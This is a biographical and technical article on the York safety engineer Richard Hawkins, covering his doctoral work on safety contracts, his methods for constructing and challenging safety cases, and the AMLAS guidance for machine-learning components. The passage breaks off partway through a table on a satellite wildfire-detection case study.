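# Richard Hawkins: career and work on safety cases for software, autonomous systems and AI

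## Career at York and doctoral work on safety contracts

Richard Hawkins is a safety engineer and Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor) in the Department of Computer Science at the University of York. He works on safety cases, the arguments developers use to justify that a system is safe enough to use, and in recent years has applied them mainly to autonomous systems and AI. He is a member of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) and leads the university's MSc in Safety Critical Systems Engineering. The university lists three courses that he teaches, on developing and reviewing safety cases, computers and safety, and security for safety-critical systems.

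### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft flying below its minimum safe height. Engineers have two broad ways of convincing a regulator that they have dealt with a new system's hazards. They can show that they followed a prescriptive standard, which sets out the steps of development, or they can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

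Britain adopted safety cases largely in response to accidents. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and 1992 regulations made them compulsory. The practice spread well beyond those industries. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) described a marked shift in European regulation from compliance with codes to developers and operators constructing their own arguments.

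Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Hawkins (2006), in *Using Safety Contracts in the Development of Safety Critical Object-Oriented Systems*, reproduces a small example from his York colleague Rob Weaver. The top box contains the main claim, or goal, that the developers have removed every known hazard or sufficiently reduced its risk. The strategy below it is to take the hazards one at a time, and each of the three hazards has its own goal below that. One hazard has been eliminated, and the evidence is a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The other two have probabilities below one in a thousand and one in a million, and the evidence is a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. Boxes at the side record the context, which here is the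 list of hazards and the targets for tolerable risk.

A reviewer can ask what supports any claim in such a diagram, but cannot use the diagram to find hazards missing from the list.

### Posts and collaborators

Hawkins has a BSc from Leeds, an MSc from Liverpool and a PhD from York, according to his University of York profile. He became a safety adviser at British Nuclear Fuels in 1997, took the Liverpool degree in information systems, and joined York as a research associate in November 2001, according to a short biography in *Developing Safety Contracts for OO Systems*, a 2003 conference paper he wrote with McDermid and Bate. He worked there for the Dependable Computing Systems Centre, which the defence company BAE Systems funded. He submitted his PhD thesis in March 2006, and by 2010 he was a research associate in another York group, the Software Systems Engineering Initiative.

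He has also worked as a software safety engineer for BAE Systems. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team* page lists the job without a year. The 2003 biography does not include it, so it probably came later, perhaps soon after the doctorate. His York profiles also give no starting year for his present lectureship or his previous post, a Senior Research Fellowship in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP).

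Hawkins has worked repeatedly with three colleagues during his career. John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York since 1987, directed the centre that Hawkins joined in 2001, supervised his thesis, and later directed the AAIP and then the CfAA. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, was a York colleague during Hawkins's doctorate and later a frequent co-author. Ibrahim Habli finished his doctorate at York in 2009 and is now research director of the CfAA. Hawkins's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Richard Hawkins 0001*, lists his first paper with Kelly in 2007 and his first with Habli in 2010.

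### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

The AAIP grew out of a review of robotics and autonomous systems that Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, published in October 2016. McDermid said in a 2019 talk, *Safety, Security and Autonomy*, that the review had identified gaps in assurance and regulation that stood in the way of the systems' benefits. The foundation pledged £10 million and the University of York £2 million, for five years from January 2018.

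Much of the money went to demonstrator projects, in which outside teams worked on real prototypes or deployments. The programme eventually funded 26 of these, and early ones dealt with manufacturing in Italy, intensive care in Derby and quarrying in Sweden. At York, researchers worked on the underlying methods, trained professionals and regulators, and collected the results in a public body of knowledge. McDermid said in the same talk that the group had begun with a bias towards expecting standard good practice in safety and security to be enough, but by 2019 there was a growing belief that autonomy was different.

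According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars*, Hawkins led the research behind AMLAS with Habli and the research behind SACE with Mike Parsons. AMLAS is York's guidance for machine-learning components, and SACE is its guidance for whole autonomous systems. In *From research to practice*, Hawkins explains that new methods are needed because machine learning is very different from traditional software and autonomous systems often work in very complicated surroundings.

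The CfAA succeeded the programme around the start of 2024. The exact date is unclear because the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* page gives the years as 2018 to 2023, while Ana MacIntosh, who led the programme's delivery, dates that job to 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page treats both as one partnership, with a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but also describes the centre as a £10 million partnership.

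### Why object-oriented software was a problem

Hawkins's doctoral thesis, which predates all of this, deals with object-oriented software rather than AI. Programmers build such software from objects, each of which combines data with the operations that may change it. Languages such as Java and C++ had made this style nearly universal outside safety-critical work, and some developers of safety-critical systems wanted its promised benefits, especially parts that are easy to change and reuse. Hawkins asked how a company that had already chosen the style could show that its software was acceptably safe. He took no position on whether the style delivers these benefits.

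Testing alone cannot show that for software of any kind. Hawkins gives the case of four 16-bit data items, which between them can take 2^64 combinations of values. At one test per millisecond, trying them all would take about 585 million years. (The thesis has 500,000 years, which is roughly right for one test per microsecond.)

Safety engineers reason backwards from hazards, which is harder in an object-oriented design. Suppose the hazard is a missile fired at a friendly target, and the cause is a wrong target location. In a conventional design, engineers can place the safety requirement on the targeting component. An object-oriented design has no such component. Targeting is the joint result of objects calling one another's operations, and these objects represent the aircraft's systems, the weapon, the target and its position. Each object may also take part in several other functions. Hawkins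 solved this by putting the safety requirements on the interactions between objects.

### From a hazard to a set of requirements

He explains the method using an invented system that manages an aircraft's stores. A store is anything the aircraft carries under its wings or body and can drop, such as a weapon or a fuel tank. One hazard is releasing a store while the aircraft is on the ground. A sensor guards against this by detecting weight on the wheels, and its signal is true on the ground and false in the air.

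The analysis of function begins with a fault tree. Hawkins starts from the last call in the release sequence, which detaches the store, and works backwards. A store can come off on the ground if the software ignores the signal or has the wrong value for it. The value can be wrong because the check, the object that holds the value, or the sensor failed. He then applies guide words to the check using SHARD, a software version of a technique from the chemical industry. He asks what happens if the call never takes place, takes place when it is not wanted, or returns a wrong value.

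A further step looks inside a single object. Hawkins draws the states that a store can be in and the transitions between them, then corrupts the transitions on purpose, for instance by letting one fire when its condition is false. In the example he considers eight faulty transitions and finds three hazardous. The other five are still bugs, but they cannot cause this particular hazard, so he sets them aside. Four requirements come out of the functional analysis:

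- the store must call the weight-on-wheels check before it detaches;
- the check must return a value;
- the value must be correct;
- the store may detach only if the value is false.

To analyse timing, Hawkins groups interactions into tasks and considers what would happen if each ran too fast or too slowly, or started too early or too late. Releasing one weapon too soon after another could be catastrophic, so he sets a minimum gap of 100 milliseconds. A slow release could also endanger the aircraft, so he gives the whole task a deadline of 50 milliseconds. The weight-on-wheels check may use 20 of these, and the call that detaches the weapon another 20.

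The data analysis identifies values that could contribute to a hazard if they were inaccurate, and sets limits on them. For example, a store's number must be a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and must belong to a store that exists. These limits catch invalid values, but Hawkins acknowledges that they miss values that are valid but wrong. They give almost no protection for the weight-on-wheels value, because true and false are both valid. If the sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft is airborne, the software can pass every check and still drop the store on the runway. Hawkins treats a sensor fault as a hardware failure and leaves it out of the software analysis.

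### Contracts with a fallback

Hawkins adapted an existing idea, the software contract, to write the requirements down. In a contract, the object that calls an operation (the client) must make sure that a precondition holds, and the object that carries it out (the supplier) then guarantees a postcondition. A safety contract covers only what keeps the interaction from contributing to a hazard, rather than everything the operation should do, as an ordinary contract does.

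Ordinary contracts also have a gap that matters here: if the client breaks the precondition, the supplier owes it nothing and may do anything. Hawkins closed the gap with an "otherwise" clause, an idea he took from the computer scientist Cliff Jones, which gives the safe response when a condition fails. The 2003 paper by Hawkins and colleagues has a contract for the same release operation without such a clause. In the thesis the contract comes to this:

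| Part | Condition | Who must meet it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | At least 100 ms have passed since the previous release | The object requesting the release | It does not make the request |
| Postcondition | The store has called the weight-on-wheels check and received "false", and the operation ends within 50 ms | The store | It does not detach, and it sets its status to "fail" |

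In either case, the fallback is not to release the store. This guards against a release on the ground but is hard to reconcile with the timing analysis, in which Hawkins classed a slow release as hazardous because an aircraft may need to drop a store to protect itself. Under this contract, a store that cannot meet its deadline is not released at all. Hawkins accepts that this could cause operational difficulties, but calls it the only acceptable response where the store might otherwise be released on the ground. He also notes that some systems have no safe state, so engineers have to choose the response with the least risk.

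The "otherwise" clause also has no effect unless the software checks its own conditions as it runs. If engineers verify the contract beforehand and leave the checks out of the finished program, a failure they missed can still become a hazard. Hawkins left the enforcement of contracts to future work.

The contracts reduce the amount of re-verification needed when the design changes. Each contract places duties on particular objects, and Hawkins describes the full set of duties for one object as a safe envelope. If an object's interactions stay the same, a programmer can rewrite its internals and re-verify only that object against its envelope. Adding an interaction requires analysis of that interaction but not of the rest of the design. The safety argument follows the same division, with one module for the software as a whole, one for the interactions and one for each class, or type, of object.

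Contracts also limit how far a specialised object may depart from the general one. For example, a new smart weapon that has to finish its release in 30 milliseconds instead of 50 is acceptable, because its guarantee is stricter than that of an ordinary store. It would not be acceptable if it needed a longer gap after the previous release, because the requesting object follows only the general contract and would call too soon.

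Reusing an object in a different system is riskier, and Hawkins opens the thesis with the standard example of the first Ariane 5 rocket. It broke up about 40 seconds after take-off in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 produced a number too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. The overflow could not have happened on Ariane 4's trajectory. In Hawkins's view, what an object must do depends on the system around it, so engineers who move it to a new system must show that it meets that system's contracts.

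### The case study and the limits of the method

Hawkins tried the method on the design of an avionics control system from a large aerospace company. The system's one identified hazard was descent below the minimum safe altitude during low-level flight. He analysed one failure that could lead to it, the software not warning the pilot that the aircraft is too low. The fault tree ended in eleven basic events. Six were interaction failures, three belonged to the data analysis, and two, a wrong setting by the pilot and a broken sensor, were outside the scope of the method.

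He finished with contracts on six operations. One covers the minimum height, which the pilot sets on a control panel. The software must return a figure above zero and no greater than 1,000 feet within 100 milliseconds, and otherwise it uses 500 feet. Hawkins says that choosing such fallback figures and the deadlines depends on expert knowledge of the system. The choice of fallback matters because, if the pilot had set 800 feet, using 500 would delay the warning through another 300 feet of descent.

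Hawkins evaluates whether the method is systematic, thorough and scalable, and whether it solves five problems he had drawn from the literature. He argues that it does, but he did not compare it with another method by running both. He writes that he could not realistically estimate even the effort involved, and that no figures existed for other approaches. Accident records would not help, since modern safety-critical systems have too few accidents for a statistically significant result. The case study is therefore good evidence that the method's author could take a realistic design from a hazard to a set of contracts, but it is no evidence that other engineers would find the same failures, or more failures than with older techniques. Hawkins says that a full evaluation would take extended use on real projects.

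The argument that the method scales is reasonable within limits. Effort depends on the number of hazards as well as the size of the program, and engineers can ignore the parts of a design that contribute to no hazard. But the number of corrupted transitions grows so quickly that larger designs need an automatic tool, which York had built.

The method is thorough only if the list of hazards is complete and the design diagrams show every interaction, and it cannot ensure either. Hawkins states the first condition as an explicit assumption in his safety argument and says that the argument fails if that assumption is false. He also left verification, which means showing that finished code meets its contracts, outside the scope of the thesis. His template for arguing that a single class is safe contains a placeholder for that evidence.

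## How to build a safety argument and challenge it

The safety argument in Hawkins's thesis depended on the assumption that engineers had found every hazard. Most safety arguments contain such assumptions, and a reader needs some reason to believe them. The reasons are usually about people and procedures, such as who listed the hazards, how they did it and who checked the list. Much of Hawkins's later work with Kelly, Habli and others deals with where these reasons belong in a safety case and what developers should do when there are grounds for doubt.

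### Separating risk from confidence

In 2011, most developers put everything into a single argument. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues blamed this practice for rambling safety cases. Authors included anything that might be relevant to safety, some of it "just in case", and readers struggled to see how the developers had dealt with each hazard. The extra material also hid gaps, so an author could leave out a necessary step without noticing.

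They proposed writing two arguments. The risk argument (which the 2011 paper calls the safety argument) contains only claims about the system and its parts, and every claim must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. For example, a claim that a component can tolerate its operating forces belongs there, supported by stress test results. A claim that the testers followed their procedure belongs in a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust one element of the risk argument.

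An assurance claim point (ACP) links the two. In a GSN diagram it is a small black rectangle on the line between two boxes, and its label leads to the confidence argument. It can mark three kinds of assertion:

- an inference, such as the step from "each hazard is mitigated" to "the system is acceptably safe";
- a piece of context, such as the list of hazards, which must suit this system and be free of errors;
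- a piece of evidence, which must be of the right kind for the claim and come from properly conducted work.

A confidence argument gives grounds for believing the assertion, identifies what is still unknown, and justifies tolerating the remaining gaps, which are called assurance deficits. Whether a deficit is tolerable depends on how likely the missing evidence is to be unfavourable, and how much it would weaken the risk argument if it were. In one example in the paper, the design document for an insulin pump was written in a commercial word processor, which might have corrupted it. The justification is that no such faults have been reported, and that tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong description anyway.

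Because developers could go on closing such gaps forever, Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on each gap to match its risk. They also accept that developers of a large safety case may have to choose which assertions get a confidence argument. Both decisions rest on expert judgement. They say that in their preliminary experience, separating confidence arguments from the core argument made arguments clearer and the core one smaller, but they give no measurements.

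### Principles and templates for software

ACPs organise an argument but do not settle what an argument about software should claim. In 2013, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew a short set of principles from existing standards and good practice. In plain words, developers should:

1. work out how the software could contribute to each hazard, and write safety requirements to deal with those contributions;
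2. preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones;
3. show that the software meets the requirements;
4. find and deal with any hazardous behaviour that the software's own design introduces.

Hawkins and colleagues number a further principle "4+1" because it applies to all four of the others. Under this principle, the more the software contributes to the system's risk, the more confidence developers need that they have followed the other four.

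They illustrate the principle about intent with a Lufthansa flight that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in 1993. The aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers help it slow down, but deploying them in the air could be catastrophic, so a safety requirement allowed them to deploy only on the ground. The detailed design defined "on the ground" as a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear. The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on only one gear, and the wheel on that gear slid on the wet runway instead of spinning. Neither device deployed, even though the software met its detailed requirements exactly. The pilots could not override the software, and two people died.

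An incident on a Boeing 777 flight from Perth in 2005 illustrates the principle about hazardous behaviour. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software correctly ignored it and used a backup. When the backup also failed, the software went back to the first accelerometer, because after a restart it no longer treated that one as faulty. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely. Hawkins and colleagues found that the main standards for aircraft, cars and general industry cover this principle the least well. The standards thoroughly cover how to show that software meets its requirements, but leave hazard analysis mostly to the engineers of the whole system.

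Argument patterns are templates that engineers can fill in to apply the principles. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, contains five patterns that fit together. The patterns date from 2008 to 2010, before the principles, and *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) explains how the two correspond.

The engineer starts with a hazard, such as a display showing the wrong altitude, and lists the ways software could contribute to it, for example by supplying a wrong value or failing to pass one on. Each contribution needs a separate claim that the developers have managed it acceptably. The engineer then works down through the tiers of the design, from high-level requirements towards code. At each tier, the template requires a claim that the design preserves the intent of the safety requirements from the tier above, and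 another that the developers have managed any new hazardous failures. Each requirement then needs evidence that the software meets it, further argument at the next tier, or both. Confidence arguments cover the "4+1" principle.

A completed template can still be a poor argument. The catalogue lets users replace some of the claims with bare assumptions, although it warns that this greatly reduces assurance. It also leaves detailed guidance on arguing from verification evidence to future work, and Hawkins's thesis has much the same gap. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) tests the patterns in two real-world case studies, with criteria that include flexibility and the ability to reveal assurance deficits. Hawkins and Kelly say these studies showed the patterns' benefits.

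Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid also compared assurance cases with their main rival, prescriptive certification, in a 2013 *Safety Science* article, *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*. They developed an assurance argument for the software of an aircraft wheel braking system, then described how developers could gain assurance in the same system by following prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, because developers who follow a prescriptive standard still need an argument to explain how their evidence bears on safety. The comparison was done on paper with one example, so it cannot show which approach produces safer software.

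### Criticisms of safety cases

By then a safety case had failed very publicly. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave reported on the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) quotes the report's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise. But Haddon-Cave strongly endorsed good safety cases, concluding that one prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

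Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the more basic objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Developers begin with the claim that their system is safe, look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore evidence against it. Hawkins links this to two other problems that Leveson and Haddon-Cave both identified. Some developers write the safety case only after finishing the system, and some treat it as a document to be delivered. A team that starts writing once the design is fixed has a strong incentive to conclude that the design is safe.

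In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins examined their own field. They rejected the premise that developers only ever write safety cases at the end, but accepted confirmation bias as a credible risk. Their main concern was that researchers had produced notations, software tools and mathematical formalisms but had done very little to find out whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. The main study of effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues described reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They added that organisations had reported very little reuse of argument patterns, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

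The evidence that safety cases help is weak, as it is for most safety activities, but this does not show that they fail. Better evidence is hard to get because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and managers are unlikely to pay to have the same system assured twice. Habli and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers first explain how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and then compare that explanation with rival ones. For instance, writing an argument by hand might help mainly because it makes engineers understand their system better. If so, tools that automate the writing could remove the benefit.

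They outlined a study of airborne software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that the standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would survey, interview and observe engineers to find out whether the engineers better understood the software's part in hazards, and would review reports of safety events over five years of operation. They thought a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for wheel-braking software in a piloted airliner but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They admitted that the study would be expensive and might not attract industry funding, and thought it more practical to observe real projects.

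### The six-stage method

Hawkins replied to the critics in 2025, in the paper that quotes the Nimrod report, arguing that existing notations are good enough and that the process of writing safety cases needs to improve. The method starts from one that Kelly published in the 1990s, in which an author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it and breaks it into smaller claims, repeating these steps until evidence can support each claim directly. Hawkins's main change is to require the author to stop after each level and look for reasons it might be wrong.

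His example is an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. In stage 1 the developers propose one level of the risk argument. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The design document defines the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard's risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to argue the claim hazard by hazard, using the hazard log, which lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

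In stage 2 the same developers look for challenges to what they have just written. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason to doubt that the argument given really supports it. In stage 3 they choose among five responses:

- rebut the challenge, by showing that it is wrong or does not apply;
- change the system or the risk argument;
- add a confidence argument, if the doubt is about something like the accuracy of a document;
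- add an operational argument, if the claim depends on how people will use or maintain the system;
- require monitoring, if contrary evidence might appear only once the system is in use.

Hawkins finds five challenges to the top level of the pump's argument:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Confidence argument about the document's authors, reviews and version control |
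| Users may modify the pump | Rebuttal, because tests before release show that it is tamper-proof |
| Patients may not use the pump as the guide describes | Operational argument about training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Confidence argument about how engineers compiled it, plus monitoring for new hazards in use |
| Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions, which the log omits | Change to the hazard log and the risk argument |

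The responses about use in service rely on operational claim points (OCPs), which *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) had introduced a year earlier. An OCP uses the same mark as an ACP, but leads to an argument that the system's operators must keep true. One of the paper's examples is an aircraft door whose emergency chute deploys automatically unless the crew first switch the door to manual. Designers can verify the chute mechanism, but opening the door safely after a normal flight depends on the crew following a procedure every time. An OCP at that point leads to an argument about crew training, rehearsal and an independent check. Operators can then concentrate on the parts of the safety case that concern them, without reading through the design.

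Fenn and colleagues divide the operational argument for an insulin pump into hospital and home use. Hospitals rely on their own procedures and audits. Patients at home receive training and follow-up visits, which take place every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established patients. Much of this evidence cannot exist when the pump is released, so the original safety case includes a commitment to collect it. When Fenn and colleagues published the idea of OCPs, they still planned to evaluate it with designers and operators. Hawkins and the same two co-authors gave further practical examples in a 2025 conference paper.

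In stage 4 the developers carry out the responses. For the pump, they write the confidence and operational arguments, add allergic reaction to the hazard log and give it its own claim alongside the other three. All four claims still need support, so the developers return to stage 1 for the next level down. Hawkins recommends keeping the settled challenges in a separate view, so that a reviewer can see them and still follow the risk argument.

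In stage 5, people who did not write the safety case review it. They may be colleagues or outsiders such as regulators. They can bring in contrary evidence from elsewhere and notice assumptions the developers never stated. The review can take place after any cycle, and Hawkins notes that problems cost much more to fix once the design is settled. In stage 6, the operators and developers watch for anything that undermines the finished case, such as a new failure, longer operating hours or an upgrade. If they find something, they work out which claims it affects and repeat the method for those parts. Meanwhile, they may have to restrict the system's use or stop it.

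### Whether the method reduces bias

The method deals well with the complaint that safety cases come too late, provided that developers follow it from the start. It deals less well with confirmation bias, because the people who wrote the claims also look for challenges to them. Hawkins tells them to concentrate on significant challenges, but they decide which ones are significant. If they find none, Hawkins counts the check itself as a reason for more confidence. A complacent team could therefore record the same result as a careful one. Independent review is the main protection against this, but it was already part of good practice.

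The pump example does not show that the method finds missing hazards. Hawkins already knew about allergic reactions, which the 2011 paper lists among the hazards of an insulin pump. That paper also lists electric shock, which the 2025 example never mentions, even after the developers have corrected the log. The example is deliberately simple and may describe a different pump, so the omission is not a flaw in a real safety case. However, the method only gives developers a place to record a hazard, and someone must think of the hazard first. The challenge that the log may be incomplete covers electric shock in principle, but the proposed confidence argument relies on rigorous procedures and qualified staff, and a team could have both and still miss the hazard.

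In 2021 Habli and colleagues asked researchers who propose new methods to say whether a case study comes from real industrial work or only illustrates the idea. They wrote that an illustration has explanatory value but no external validity, meaning it gives no grounds for expecting the same result elsewhere. The pump is an illustration by that standard. Hawkins did not measure whether the method reduces bias, and he leaves validation on more complex systems and by independent developers to further work. A direct test would give several teams the same design with some hazards removed from the log, and count how many of the missing hazards they find with and without the method.

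Hawkins's *Publications* page, which includes conference papers from 2026, lists no title that describes a trial of the six-stage method. Another group may have run a trial, or a company may be using the method without publishing the results, but Hawkins has so far published no evidence that it makes safety cases less biased or systems safer.

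## AMLAS: a safety case for a machine-learning component

The argument patterns that Hawkins and Kelly wrote for software rely on engineers being able to break a safety requirement down, tier by tier, until they reach code. Engineers can't do this for a neural network that finds pedestrians in video. They collect images with the pedestrians labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings until its output mostly matches the labels. No engineer writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian or can find one by inspecting the finished network.

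Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, list three assumptions of existing software assurance methods that fail for a machine-learned model. The methods assume that developers work by breaking down requirements, that people can understand and analyse the result, and that test coverage shows when testing is sufficient. Coverage is often measured as the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Processing one image can run every line of a neural network's code, so full coverage gives almost no evidence that the network will handle the next image correctly. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. Hawkins's thesis made that point with four data items, and a single frame of high-definition video has about 6.2 million.

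### The six stages

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out York's alternative in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers work through its six stages while they build the model. At the end of each stage they fill in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form a safety case for the component.

| Stage | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Claim it supports |
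|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Requirements for the model, and results of validating them | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones |
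| Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of decisions, validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| Model learning | The model's requirements, development data, internal test data | The model, a development log, internal test results | The way the developers built the model is sufficient |
| Verification | The model, its requirements, verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each of its safety requirements |
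| Deployment | The model, system requirements and descriptions, operating scenarios | A log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results | The component still meets its allocated requirements inside the system |

The verification results are the most direct evidence of whether the model meets its requirements. The arguments about data and training are confidence arguments, attached at assurance claim points, because good data make a safe model possible but cannot guarantee one.

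### From a pedestrian to a box in an image

During scoping, engineers use the hazard analysis of the whole car to decide what the component must do to control the risk. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement would also apply to a detector that did not use machine learning. If other components or a human driver provide a backup, engineers may be able to set less demanding requirements for the model, but they have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

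The next stage turns this into a requirement developers can measure. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian it finds. Every box must be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

That translation takes a lot of judgement. The original requirement does not include the 10% figure, so someone has to decide how wrong a pedestrian's position can be before the car responds unsafely, what that error amounts to in pixels, and what "close to the crossing" means. The bound also covers only part of the original intent, because a model could satisfy it by drawing no boxes, or by drawing a box around just a pedestrian's shoes.

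Hawkins and colleagues therefore add requirements for performance and robustness. The model must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so across the expected range of lighting and regardless of the person's pose. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them to check whether it behaves safely.

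A model with a high accuracy score may still be unsafe. If 95% of frames contained no pedestrian, a model that never reported one would be right 95% of the time. Errors also differ in their consequences. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. They warn that relying on one measure can produce a system that passes its tests but behaves in unintended ways.

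A later worked example shows how easily this can happen. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of AMLAS, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that must recognise stop signs. Its detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, keep false detections below 1% per frame, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. They combine these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. But a detector that found 90% of the signs, placed every box perfectly and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90 while missing twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that a chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but their own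 threshold would not pass that check.

They list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as one of the open questions for AMLAS. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) surveyed the subject in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and noted that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

### Data that developers must not see

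Developers next specify the data in terms of four properties. Relevant data match the place and equipment in which the model will work. Complete data cover the expected variations, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data have a suitable number of examples of each kind. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use the model for women too.

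Completeness is hard because each kind of variation multiplies the number of combinations the data must cover. A system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction has 16,856 combinations. Developers will rarely have images of them all, so they must identify the gaps and explain why these are tolerable.

The developers then divide the data into three sets. They train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data, which they have not used for training. They record their choices in a log, including how they traded one kind of error against another. A model is tested on the verification data only once they consider it fit for release. People independent of the developers gather this data to find realistic ways of making the model fail.

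The developers must not see the verification data, because they could train a model to handle those specific images without fixing the general weakness the images exposed. For example, a network might learn the ten foggy pictures in the verification set and still fail in fog. The verification team can also choose unusual combinations that ordinary data would probably lack, such as fog, ice and a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Because such a set deliberately contains more hard cases than ordinary driving, its failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

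Engineers may also use formal verification to prove that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about the value of such proofs, because knowing that the answer for one image stays the same after a tiny change to every pixel does little to help engineers predict what the model will do in rain.

A failure at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. If most errors occur on images taken in bright sunlight, the developers may need to collect more such images. If no candidate model can meet the requirements, they may have to reconsider the requirements. Developers who learn exactly which images the model got wrong can tune the next model to those images, so the verification team needs new ones to repeat verification.

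### Putting the model into the system

A model that passes verification can still fail in the car, where the camera, computer and surroundings may differ from what the developers assumed. In the deployment stage, engineers predict the errors the model will make, design the system to tolerate them, and test it in realistic scenarios such as crossing a roundabout.

One of the 2021 examples is a pedestrian detector that cannot achieve its required 80% accuracy on every frame, so the car acts on the majority result from a series of frames. If the detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, the majority result from five frames would be right about 94% of the time. The real gain could be much smaller, because consecutive frames look alike and a model that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

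Paterson and colleagues revised this stage in 2025. Developers now log their assumptions about the hardware, software and environment, check the real platform against them, and test the model again on it. This matters because a small on-board computer may need a compressed version of the network, which can perform worse than the one the developers verified.

They also give more weight to monitoring in service. After a hospital AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, a hazard emerged that the design analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The finding led to a review of the hazard analysis, on which scoping depends.

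### Detecting wildfires from orbit

The 2023 wildfire paper takes one component through the process, although it was deployed only in simulation. Hawkins and Picardi worked with Lucy Donnell and Murray Ireland of the Glasgow company Craft Prospect on a network for eight small satellites. The network would find fires in images taken over Oregon and send short text alerts to the ground before the much larger images. NASA's existing fire service, FIRMS, could take up to about 51 hours to report a fire.

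The system had two hazards, missing a fire and sending firefighters to one that did not exist. These led to four requirements:

| System requirement | Requirement on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 or more pixels (about 180 metres) outside the fire | Met in internal tests; one rural or industrial verification image had a misplaced fire |
| Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because this depends mainly on satellite passes and communications | Outside the study |
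| Identify 95% of active fires in the satellite's images | Detect 95% of fires above a set intensity | Met in internal and integration tests |
| Raise no more false alarms than FIRMS, about 52 a month | No more than 52 a month | Depends on how strictly one reads the images |

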